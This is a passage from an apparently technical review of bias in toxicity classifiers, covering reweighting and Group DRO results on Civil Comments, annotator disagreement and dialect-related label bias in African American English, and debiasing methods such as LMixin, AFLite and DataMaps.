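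| Group mentioned | Test comments | BPSN AUC | Error gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 276 | 0.780 / 0.884 / 0.866 | 19.9 / 21.7 / 20.5 | 0.077 / 0.232 / 0.017 |
| Black | 146 | 0.764 / 0.822 / 0.839 | 16.7 / 22.8 / 14.7 | 0.085 / 0.230 / 0.027 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.801 / 0.917 / 0.896 | 16.5 / 12.6 / 13.7 | 0.087 / 0.153 / −0.004 |
| Jewish | 83 | 0.850 / 0.928 / 0.883 | 11.6 / – / – | 0.134 / 0.160 / 0.011 |
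| Muslim | 247 | 0.823 / 0.910 / 0.894 | 9.3 / 6.9 / 7.0 | 0.061 / 0.092 / −0.014 |
| Male | 506 | 0.865 / 0.925 / 0.885 | 5.1 / 5.9 / 5.9 | 0.033 / 0.085 / 0.010 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.912 / 0.972 / 0.938 | 3.8 / 1.7 / 1.2 | 0.032 / 0.049 / −0.008 |
| Female | 566 | 0.880 / 0.940 / 0.892 | 3.6 / 4.1 / 3.8 | 0.029 / 0.069 / 0.007 |

With both methods, BPSN AUC rose for all eight groups, so harmless comments about a group were less likely to score above toxic comments that didn't mention it. But BNSP AUC fell for every group with enough toxic comments to measure it. For white people, it dropped from 0.948 to 0.830 with reweighting, so toxic comments that mentioned them were more likely to score below harmless comments that didn't. Subgroup AUC didn't change. The methods moved comments about each group down the ranking without making the model better at telling toxic comments from harmless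 ones within the group.

The error gaps did not consistently shrink. With reweighting, they widened for comments about white and Black people and narrowed for those about gay people, Muslims and Christians. These changes involve very few comments. If the background's error rate stayed the same, the widening amounts to about five more errors on comments about white people and about nine more on comments about Black people. This is too little evidence to conclude that reweighting widens error gaps, but it clearly didn't close them here.

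Two groups with the same FPR and FNR can also have different overall error rates if more of one group's comments are toxic. In the version of Civil Comments in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for testing models on data that differs from their training data, 28% of the test comments that mention white people are toxic. Suppose a classifier has an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 40% for every group. It makes errors on 12.6% of comments in a group where 28% are toxic, but on only 5% in a group where 8% are toxic, a gap of 7.6 points. Some of the 20-point gap for white people probably arises this way, but Surana doesn't report the two error rates separately.

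Reweighting and group DRO both worsened calibration. Ordinary training had an overall ECE of only 0.013, but that figure mostly reflects the background, which makes up most of the test set. The ECE for comments about white people was 0.087, and reweighting raised it to about 0.257. Group DRO brought the ECE gaps close to zero, mainly by raising the background's ECE from 0.010 to 0.118. Calibration also worsened for seven of the eight groups, so closing the gaps did not benefit the people mentioned in comments.

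Small groups show some calibration error by chance, so part of the 0.134 gap for comments about Jewish people may not be real. Under Group DRO, the 95% interval for this gap runs from −0.024 to 0.122, so the gap could still be nearly as large as the original. But chance is unlikely to explain why the gap for comments about white people tripled, because all three models scored the same 276 comments.

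### How ranking can improve while errors remain

BPSN AUC can rise by 0.1 while the error gap stays the same, because an AUC averages over all pairs of comments. In an invented example, four toxic background comments score 0.95, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.35. Of ten harmless comments about a group, eight score 0.40 and two score 0.60. The toxic comment scores higher in 28 of the 40 pairs, so the BPSN AUC is 0.70.

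After reweighting, the eight harmless comments score 0.10 and the other two score 0.97. Every toxic comment now scores higher than the eight but not the two, so the toxic comment scores higher in 32 pairs and the BPSN AUC rises to 0.80. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the same two harmless comments as before. At 0.9, it now flags both of them, though it flagged neither before reweighting.

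In Surana's experiment, reweighting similarly lowered the average score of harmless comments about white people from 0.214 to 0.129, but raised the share scoring above 0.9 from 0.5% to 10.4%. After ordinary training, no harmless comment about white people, Muslims or gay people scored above 0.99. After reweighting, 3.8%, 2.5% and 4.3% of them did, respectively, and after Group DRO, 3.3%, 1.5% and 2.1% did. These percentages above 0.99 represent between two and seven comments per group. A site that automatically removes only comments scoring above 0.99 would have kept all of these comments under ordinary training.

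Heavy weights may explain the high scores. If a few toxic comments about white people each count many times over, training strongly pushes the model to give very high scores to anything that resembles them. The comment "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" went from 0.68 under ordinary training to 0.99 with reweighting and 0.98 with Group DRO. In other cases, the labels may be wrong. One comment labelled benign says that someone "needs to taste trash himself", which many readers would call an insult, and its score rose from 0.81 to 0.99.

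### Attempts to repair the gaps after training

Surana then tried three corrections that leave the trained model alone.

*Temperature scaling* divides the model's logit by a constant T before converting it to a score. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.09. After reweighting, scores are too extreme for one group and about right for another, and a single constant can't correct that. After Group DRO, most harmless comments in the three groups also scored slightly higher than before. Temperature scaling can't lower every score because it only moves scores towards or away from 0.5. Subtracting a constant from the logits might have worked better. The search returned T = 1.0, which leaves scores unchanged, for all three models. This is surprising because their overall ECEs differ tenfold, so the search may also have been faulty.

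*Group thresholds* apply a different cut-off to comments about each group. Surana used the ordinary model and chose each threshold to minimise the error gap on separate validation data. On the test set, the gap for white people fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and the gap for Muslims grew from 9.3 to 11.2. Surana attributes this to confident errors that are mixed in with the truly toxic comments, where no threshold can separate them. The subgroup AUC for white people was only 0.763, which is consistent with this explanation.

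A developer could still equalise FPRs with group thresholds by raising the threshold for comments about white people until their FPR matched the background's, but the classifier would then miss more abuse in those comments. Surana's measure counts both errors, so raising the threshold may not reduce the gap. Matching the FPRs would also be harder after reweighting, because 3.8% of harmless comments about white people then score above 0.99, and an FPR below 3.8% would require an even higher threshold.

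*Deferral* sends the model's least confident decisions to human moderators. Under ordinary training, deferring 30% of comments cut the error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%. The gaps for comments about men and women almost vanished, but the gap for comments about white people fell only to 11.4 points. The model still misclassified roughly 12% of the comments about white people that it didn't defer, and moderators never saw these errors because the model had classified those comments with high confidence.

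Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, had found the same problem on five datasets, including Civil Comments. They compared each model with a benchmark that had the same number of correct and incorrect decisions at every level of deferral, but distributed without regard to group. The models did worse than this benchmark on the worst-performing group, so deferral mostly helped groups that already had high accuracy.

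The two papers reach different conclusions about combining Group DRO with deferral. In Surana's experiment, the error rate rose as the Group DRO model deferred more comments, and Surana concludes that the two methods don't work together. But Jones and colleagues found that deferral consistently improved worst-group accuracy after Group DRO, at about the rate of their even-handed benchmark. They used only four groups, based on the label and whether a comment mentions Christianity, and their Group DRO models already had fairly similar accuracy across groups. Surana's version seems to have worked less well, since background comments kept 83% of the total weight. Small batches may be the reason, because most batches of 16 comments contain nothing from a rare group, so its weight has few chances to grow. The failure therefore reflects this particular model more than Group DRO in general.

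### Worst-group accuracy on Civil Comments

Surana tested one small model on one corpus, and the intervals don't cover variation between training runs. Performance also depended heavily on the corpus. The ordinary model's AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564 on HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts.

Surana's groups may also be incomplete. About 12% of the test comments in *WILDS* mention women, compared with fewer than 3% in Surana's test set. *WILDS* includes only comments that annotators checked for identities, while Surana sampled from all 1.8 million comments, of which annotators checked only about a quarter. Most comments that mention women, Muslims or other groups therefore probably ended up in the background and got its weight. Reweighting might work better with complete annotations.

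Other researchers have used better-annotated data, but most of them measure worst-group accuracy instead of gaps between groups. *WILDS* divides comments into 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels, and reports the lowest accuracy in any of them. This is the lowest value of 1 − FPR or 1 − FNR across the identities. If worst-group accuracy is 70%, no identity's FPR or FNR exceeds 30%, but the gap between two identities in either rate could be anywhere from 0 to 30 points.

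With DistilBERT, ordinary training had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Giving toxic and benign comments equal weight, without using identities at all, raised the worst group to 69.2% and lowered the average to 89.8%. Group DRO on the same two classes reached 69.1%. This is a big improvement for the worst group, but the accuracies after Group DRO show how much disparity was left:

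| Group mentioned | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 27.8% | 20.4% |
| White | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| LGBTQ | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Muslim | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Christian | 7.4% | 30.8% |

The classifier flagged harmless comments about Black people almost four times as often as harmless comments about Christians. *WILDS* also reports results for models trained with weights that balanced mentions of Black people along with the labels. These models did slightly better on comments about Black people but worse on some other groups, such as harmless comments about LGBTQ people. Their worst-group accuracy stayed between 65.6% and 70.0%. Some of the remaining gap may come from noisier labels for certain groups, which no choice of weights would fix.

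Simple balancing works about as well as Group DRO on this benchmark. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tried 50 settings for each method and trained each setting five times. With BERT, worst-group accuracy was 61.3% for ordinary training, 72.0% for reweighting by label and identity, 71.8% for dropping comments until the groups were equal, and 69.9% for Group DRO. The differences among the last three are within the margin of error. The identity groups used in training were based only on whether a comment mentioned any of the eight identities, so even coarse identity information helped.

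They also found that developers need identity labels most when choosing between trained models. Across four datasets, selecting models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered each method's worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points. Developers who hide identities from the model can still use them to make this choice, provided they have collected them.

Progress since then has been slow. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists results for a dozen methods on Civil Comments. Worst-group accuracy is 58.6% with ordinary training, 69.0% with Group DRO and 72.9% with the best method, barely above what Idrissi and colleagues got from simple reweighting. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also reports higher worst-group accuracy than Group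 DRO, using fewer group labels.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) got similar results without identity labels. They had a language model propose patterns in the text that might mislead a classifier, tested whether the classifier relied on them, and used the patterns to define groups. Retraining only the classifier's last layer on balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa started out worse than BERT, although it is the stronger model on many language tasks. A better base model can still help. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reports that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was a third to almost a half smaller for Google's newer models than for DistilBERT with robust training.

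These averages can hide a shift from one kind of harm to another. Ravuru and Srivastava also used their patterns with a different training method. Compared with a version based on single words, the resulting model made fewer errors on harmless comments about each of the eight identities but more errors on toxic ones. Its worst-group accuracy was also lower (66.0% versus 69.3%).

Results also depend on which groups are tested. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) added groups defined by pairs of identities, such as comments that mention both women and Muslims, for a total of 72 groups. Every method's worst-group accuracy fell, including Group DRO's. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) is one of the few papers to evaluate methods by fairness between groups as well as accuracy. On comments about ethnic groups, its version of robust training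 had the best trade-off between the two among the methods it compared, but this doesn't show that the disparity disappeared.

Both kinds of weighting also depend on correct labels. Group DRO is especially vulnerable to labelling errors because it gives more weight to groups with high losses, and a mislabelled comment tends to have a high loss. When Jo and colleagues randomly flipped 30% of the training labels in a set of bird photographs, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%. In toxicity data, if annotators often mark harmless comments about one group as toxic, Group DRO may put more weight on those mistakes.

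## Studies of annotators and the labels they give

Masking, balancing and reweighting leave the training labels unchanged, so none corrects labels that are wrong more often for one group. To find out how much of the disparity is already in the labels, researchers have varied who labels the data or what the annotators know.

### Three reasons why annotators disagree

Developers often call any unexpected label "noise". Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research to break this noise into parts. They write the label that annotator i gives text j on occasion t as

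label = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt,

where μ_j is the true label, β_j is error due to the difficulty of the text, ρ_i is the annotator's stable tendencies and σ_ijt is passing lapses, such as those due to fatigue. For subjective tasks such as hate speech detection, they let the true label itself differ between annotators. They tested the model on pairs of sentences, not on toxicity data, but it helps to separate three things that toxicity researchers often run together.

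*Random error* is a slip, such as a tired annotator clicking the wrong button. *Group-dependent error*, or label bias, happens when many annotators misread one group's text in the same way. In African American English, for example, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday", and an annotator who doesn't know this may mark it as rude. *Real disagreement* happens when annotators understand a text equally well but differ about whether it is offensive.

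Hiring more annotators reduces only random error. The table gives the chance that a majority of annotators will call a harmless tweet toxic, assuming each independently has some chance of doing so.

| Chance that one annotator is wrong | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 11 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, from random slips | 6% | 1% |
| 60%, from misreading the dialect | 68% | 75% |

If most annotators share a misunderstanding, extra labels make the wrong answer more likely. The developer needs to give those annotators context or use annotators who know the dialect. If 60% of well-informed annotators find a joke offensive and 40% don't, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the split. The developer then has to train the model to predict the split or decide whose view the site will enforce.

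### Errors that depend on dialect

The best-known evidence of group-dependent error comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). They used an existing model to estimate the probability that each tweet was in African American English, based on its words, then correlated that probability with the labels in the Davidson and Founta datasets.

| Dataset | Label | Tweets | Correlation with AAE |
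|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 19,190 | 0.42 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 1,430 | −0.06 |
| Davidson | Neither | 4,163 | −0.41 |
| Founta | Abusive | 27,150 | 0.36 |
| Founta | Hateful | 4,965 | 0.14 |
| Founta | Spam | 14,030 | −0.10 |
| Founta | Normal | 53,851 | −0.31 |

Almost all of these correlations held up when the tweets containing any one word were left out. The exception was the correlation with the "hateful" label, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets that contained a reclaimed slur.

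Classifiers trained on these labels wrongly flagged AAE tweets far more often than tweets in white-aligned English. The Davidson classifier called 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For the Founta classifier's "abusive" label, the rates were 26.0% and 4.5%. A smaller gap appeared when the team used self-reported race instead of estimated dialect. On 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 survey participants, the Davidson classifier gave tweets by African American authors an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white authors.

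None of this proves that the annotators were wrong. The Davidson dataset began with a search for terms from a list of hate speech terms, so its AAE tweets all use those terms. Even perfect labels could correlate with dialect in such a sample. For the survey participants' tweets, Sap, Card and colleagues assume that tweets are equally toxic on average across dialects. That seems reasonable, but they acknowledge that checking it would take a deep understanding of how each community uses profanity.

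Their experiment on annotators is stronger evidence because every group of workers rated the same tweets. They sampled 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and collected five annotations of each tweet from each of three separate groups. One group saw only the tweet, another saw the tweet and its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. Every worker answered whether the tweet could offend anyone and whether it offended them personally. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

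| Information given | Workers | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 143 | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 81 | 30.1% | 18.0% |

When workers were given information about dialect or race, the share of AAE tweets they thought could offend someone fell by 9 to 12 percentage points. Information about race also reduced how often the tweets offended the workers themselves. Information about dialect had a smaller effect on this, which was not statistically significant.

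However, besides a dialect or race label, the workers received instructions saying that a certain reclaimed slur and the suffix "-ass" are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the instructions and the dialect or race label, and some workers may have given the answer that the instructions suggested. About three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap, Card and colleagues note that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced their answers. The sample also included tweets that the original annotators had called toxic, and the results don't show whether the information led workers to excuse real abuse as well.

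The wording of the question mattered more than the information. Without information, workers were 15.6 points more likely to say that an AAE tweet could offend someone than that it offended them. A dataset builder who asks whether a tweet could offend anyone will therefore collect many more toxic labels from the same people.

Recruiting Black annotators may not remove this kind of error. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, five of them in AAE without swearing. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. A second study, with 173 participants and 571 posts, many containing swear words or slurs, also found no significant difference by race. But conservative participants rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal participants did, and they rated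 posts containing a reclaimed slur as considerably more racist.

These studies suggest that annotators react more to particular words than to the grammar of AAE, and that knowing what those words mean affects their labels more than their race does. The studies don't establish how much of the gap in classifiers' errors comes from the labels. Other researchers have tried a more direct test, which is to correct the labels and retrain the model.

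### Differences in what people find offensive

Annotators' racist beliefs were much more strongly correlated with their ratings of posts that attack Black people than with their ratings of AAE posts. In the 641-person study, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues measured these beliefs with a standard questionnaire, with items such as whether discrimination is still a problem in the United States. Participants who scored higher rated the five anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They tended to rate the AAE posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09. Racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation in racism ratings of the anti-Black posts and less than 1% of the variation for the AAE posts.

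| Participants' attitude | Correlation with racism ratings of anti-Black posts |
|---|---|
| Hate speech is harmful | 0.53 |
| Altruism | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |

An annotator pool's beliefs may affect under-protection more than false alarms on AAE. The participants gave their own opinions rather than applying a site's rules, which probably made the differences larger. One of the posts was "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Someone who calls this harmless understands the words, so telling annotators about the author's dialect wouldn't change the label.

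Differences in toxicity ratings between demographic groups can almost disappear on average and still be large for individual comments. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of American raters label 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and one as neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people and a third neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment, for a total of 382,500 annotations.

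Overall, the odds of giving a more toxic rating were about 4% higher for LGBTQ raters than for the control pool, while African American raters did not differ significantly from the control pool. For identity attacks, the odds were about 10% higher for LGBTQ raters and 6% higher for African American raters. These differences are small, perhaps partly because the recruiting firm had selected the people whose answers to 50 practice questions best matched the expected ones.

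But for about 12% of comments, the control pool's average rating differed from that of each of the other pools by at least one point on a four-point scale. The disagreements went in both directions. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. No control rater objected to a comment calling homosexuality a deviation from normal human behaviour, which all five LGBTQ raters called toxic. A model trained only on the control pool's labels could learn to flag the harmless comment and pass the hostile one.

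Some of these disagreements are random, since two sets of five people from the same pool would also differ on some comments. However, 71% of the comments with large disagreements mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments with none. Chance alone would not explain this difference unless ratings of comments that mention an identity are generally less consistent.

### Disagreement within a community

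Asking members of the affected group works best if they agree with each other. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested this with three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (an insult for gay men) and the b-word (an insult for women). They selected 100 posts containing each slur, and 21 people from communities that have reclaimed these words each annotated the posts for one slur.

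The annotators said whether each use was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not. The first three rows of the table give agreement as Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance level). The last two give the average distance between the share of annotators who would report a post and its Perspective API score for attacks on identity.

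| | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: is it derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Agreement: report, author in the group | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Agreement: report, author outside it | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Distance from Perspective, author in the group | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Distance from Perspective, author outside it | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Agreement was low on every question. The alpha of −0.06 may be misleading, though, because alpha can be close to zero even when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Perspective gave every post with the n-word a score of at least 0.40. The annotators' answers were close to those scores when they imagined an outsider, so most annotators probably said "report" in that case.

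When the annotators imagined a Black author instead, their answers were much further from Perspective's scores. The same person could want a post reported or left up depending on who they imagined had written it, and a label for the text alone can't record that difference. Chance and colleagues oppose solving this by predicting authors' identities, because that would support surveillance.

They interpret the low agreement as evidence that communities hold a range of views about reclaimed slurs. That is surely part of the explanation, and one interviewee said that "different people are just going to have a different emotional response". But some disagreement came from missing context. One annotator thought a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" referred to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. The annotators had no training and could not see the conversation around each post, so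 the study can't separate different values from different guesses about what a post meant. It also can't show how common each view is in the wider community, because it had six to nine annotators per slur, recruited through groups for AI researchers.

### Whose standards a majority enforces

If people genuinely disagree, the make-up of the annotator pool determines which view the labels reflect. Chen and Lee (2026) simulated this in *Whose Judgments Count?* with 501,540 ratings of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The 16,221 American raters had scored comments for toxicity and said whether the site should remove them. Women asked for removal more often than men, LGB people more often than non-LGB people, and Asian, Black and Hispanic people more often than white people. Women did so even though they rated the same comments as slightly less toxic than men did, so a toxicity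 rating is not a reliable substitute for a decision about removal.

For each simulation, Chen and Lee drew a team of 20 moderators with a chosen demographic mix. For each comment, one team member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. Chen and Lee then calculated how much the average toxicity of the remaining comments fell, as rated by each group. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women shrank from 22.5% to 12%.

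A team that matched the US population did not protect everyone equally. Across this team and three others based on real groups of moderators and internet users, the reduction for Black people was between 10.6% and 13.5%, the lowest of the four racial groups. For LGB people it was between 9.3% and 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else. LGB people got equal protection only when they made up about 40% of the team. When a majority of five moderators had to agree, LGB people needed to make up about 70% of the team, and Black people needed to make up about 60% to get the same protection as white people. Matching annotators to the population can therefore leave a minority outvoted on comments where its members disagree with everyone else.

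Some of this in-group advantage may come from the method. Each comment had only about five raters, so a group's toxicity score for a comment may depend on one or two people. If the simulation chooses one of them as the moderator, that person's removal decision will tend to match their rating. This would make groups with more moderators look better protected even if people disagreed at random. Chen and Lee acknowledge this link and also tested other voting rules using estimated decisions, but they adjusted the estimates to match the observed relationship between removal and toxicity ratings, so the problem may remain. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that a majority vote can override a minority's standards.

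A developer can avoid a simple majority vote by training a model to predict how different people would label a comment. Chen and Lee recommend jury learning, in which the developer specifies which groups the classifier should reflect and in what proportions. Someone still has to choose whose standards the classifier applies, but jury learning makes that choice explicit.

### Whether there is a true label

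One objection to the idea of label bias is that, if no neutral ground truth exists, calling one set of labels biased may just mean preferring another. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth by choosing categories, sources and experts. In their example, a model that sorted Martian terrain into 14 types was 74% accurate, while one that used five broader types was 92% accurate. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) similarly objects to treating all differences between annotators as noise. On this view, the workers who knew a tweet's dialect gave different labels from those who didn't, but their labels weren't better.

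Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) object in *Subjective Isms?* that accepting every annotator's view as valid gives equal standing to all positions on racism and sexism. They distinguish hate from offence and want researchers to base definitions of hate on theory. Under this distinction, the comment about Black doctors can be racist whether or not a given reader takes offence. But the distinction doesn't settle which theory of hate to use, and many toxicity datasets are built by asking annotators directly about rudeness or offence.

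Another reply is that a site can choose a standard and measure errors against it. Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive labelling, which records what annotators believe, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply one stated rule. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends the prescriptive approach for content moderation. If a site's rule allows swearing that isn't aimed at anyone, then marking a cheerful tweet as a violation because it contains such swearing is an error, whatever the annotator feels about swearing. Critics can still argue that the rule is unfair, but they know what it is. Written definitions don't guarantee consistent labels, however. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues note that the Davidson and Founta annotators had detailed definitions,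 and those datasets still show signs of bias against AAE.

The objection is right that offence often has no single correct label, but labels based on a misunderstanding are still mistakes. Someone who marks "I saw his ass yesterday" as sexual has misread the sentence and would probably change the label after learning what it means, whereas someone can fully understand a reclaimed slur and still object to it. Högberg and colleagues argue that labels are reliable only in a particular context and that researchers should document the choices behind them, but they don't conclude that all labels are equally good.

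### Fairness scores based on the same labels

Biased labels also affect tests of whether a remedy worked. In the earlier example of two equally toxic dialects, annotators wrongly label as toxic 180 of 900 benign comments in dialect A and 45 of 900 in dialect B. The table compares a perfect classifier with one that copies the annotators exactly. Each cell gives the rate for dialect A, then for dialect B.

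| | True FPR | FPR according to the labels | FNR according to the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 64% / 31% |
| Copy of the annotators | 20% / 5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

When scored against the labels, the copy has no disparity, although it flags harmless comments in dialect A four times as often as in dialect B. The perfect classifier appears to miss far more abuse in dialect A than in dialect B. A developer who used these scores to choose a model would pick the copy.

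Real classifiers don't copy their annotators exactly, so some disparity still shows up. Sap, Card and colleagues found that the Davidson classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets, but they counted only tweets that the annotators had called inoffensive. That figure excludes any harmless tweets that the annotators had wrongly marked as offensive. If the classifier flagged most of those too, the true rate was higher.

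This problem affects some of the earlier experiments more than others. Dixon and colleagues fixed the labels of their template sentences in advance, so their results don't depend on annotators' opinions. Most tests of dialect use crowdworkers' labels. Xia and colleagues avoided using them for their extra AAE sample, but they had to assume that every tweet in it was harmless.

If annotators really disagree, a model's score also depends on whose labels the test set uses. Goyal and colleagues trained a separate model on each annotator pool's labels and compared the models' AUCs on three test sets, including HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate speech detectors.

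| Test set | Control model | LGBTQ model | African American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The LGBTQ model was the best of the three on the template sentences and HateCheck but the worst on Civil Comments, whose labels come from ordinary crowdworkers. It may have been worse at recognising toxicity in news comments, or its scores may have differed from the crowdworkers' labels in the same way that LGBTQ raters' labels do. Either would lower its AUC, so the AUC can't show which explanation is right.

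A developer can check for this without relabelling the whole training set. People who know the dialect could relabel a smaller test set with the surrounding conversation available. Where groups of raters still disagree, the developer could report error rates separately for each group. With 500 harmless tweets per dialect and a false positive rate of about 10%, the margin of error for each dialect would be about ±2.6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect gaps as large as those in the Davidson and Founta classifiers.

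## Experiments on word cues and dialect: filtering compared with relabelling

Classifiers trained on quite different collections of tweets flag African American English (AAE) more often than white-aligned English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained the same kind of simple word-counting classifier on five datasets: the Davidson and Founta datasets, and those by Waseem and Hovy, Waseem alone, and Golbeck and colleagues. They then ran each classifier on tweets by two groups of people, one estimated to write mostly black-aligned English and the other mostly white-aligned English. The estimates came from an existing model built from census data and the words people use in different neighbourhoods.

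| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

These are flag rates, not error rates, because nobody had labelled the tweets for abuse. Part of the gap could come from how often each group swears, so Davidson and colleagues also compared tweets that contained the same word. The Founta classifier classified more than 99% of tweets with the n-word (in the spelling common in AAE) as hateful or abusive, whichever set they came from. It did the same with the b-word.

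The n-word appears in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and the b-word appears in 1.7% and 0.5%. If few tweets contain both, the two words account for about 3.3 points of the 14.8-point gap in how often the Founta classifier flags the two sets, and other features of the text must account for the rest.

Newer classifiers also tend to rate African American English (AAE) as more toxic than standard American English. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, gave AAE toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average.

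### Three ways to weaken a cue

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies too much on certain words or on dialect can try to weaken those cues without changing any labels. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared three methods on the Founta data, using RoBERTa-large as the classifier. They dropped the spam and merged "abusive" and "hateful" into one toxic label, which left 32,000 toxic and 54,000 benign tweets.

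*LMixin* trains two models together. A bias-only model sees nothing but the suspicious cue, such as the number of swear words in a tweet. The main model sees the whole text. Training fits their combined prediction,

softmax(log p + g(x) log b),

where p holds the main model's probabilities for the two labels, b holds the bias-only model's, and g(x) is a learned number that sets how much the cue counts for tweet x. An extra penalty discourages the ensemble from setting g to zero and ignoring the cue.

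Suppose g is 1 and the bias-only model gives every tweet with a swear word a 0.9 probability of being toxic. If the tweet is toxic, the main model can output 0.5 and the combined prediction is still 0.9, so the main model gains little from learning that swear words signal toxicity. If the tweet is benign, the main model has to output 0.1 to bring the combined prediction down to 0.5, so it has to learn what distinguishes harmless swearing from toxic swearing. After training, the developer uses only the main model.

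*AFLite* filters the data instead. It repeatedly trains simple linear classifiers on random parts of the dataset, tests them on the rest, and discards the tweets that most of them get right. This assumes that a tweet probably contains a superficial cue if very simple models can label it correctly.

*DataMaps* also filters, but it uses the full model's behaviour during training. After each pass through the data, it records the probability the model assigns to the annotators' label for each tweet. Tweets with a consistently high probability are "easy", those with a low one are "hard", and those whose probability changes a lot are "ambiguous". The developer then trains a new model on only one of these subsets.

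Zhou and colleagues kept a third of the data in each filtered set and preserved the original share of toxic tweets. They also trained on a random third for comparison, since a smaller dataset can change error rates by itself.

### Results for swear words and identity terms

The team sorted suspicious words into three lists: neutral identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim", possibly offensive identity terms (slurs, including reclaimed ones), and swear words unrelated to identity. In the table below, "correlation" is the correlation in the training data between a tweet containing a swear word and being labelled toxic. The last two columns give false positive rates (FPRs) for benign test tweets that contain words from a list. All model results are averages over three runs.

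| | Correlation | Accuracy | FPR, swear words | FPR, neutral identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.67 | 94.2% | 64.7% | 10.2% |
| LMixin, swear words | – | 89.7% | 43.7% | 14.0% |
| LMixin, all three lists | – | 90.4% | 44.6% | 11.2% |
| Random third | 0.67 | 94.1% | 67.2% | 9.3% |
| AFLite | 0.60 | 93.9% | 68.0% | 11.3% |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 0.58 | 94.3% | 64.4% | 7.4% |
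| DataMaps, hard | 0.58 | 94.5% | 62.0% | 6.3% |
| DataMaps, easy | 0.77 | 94.0% | 60.3% | 5.9% |

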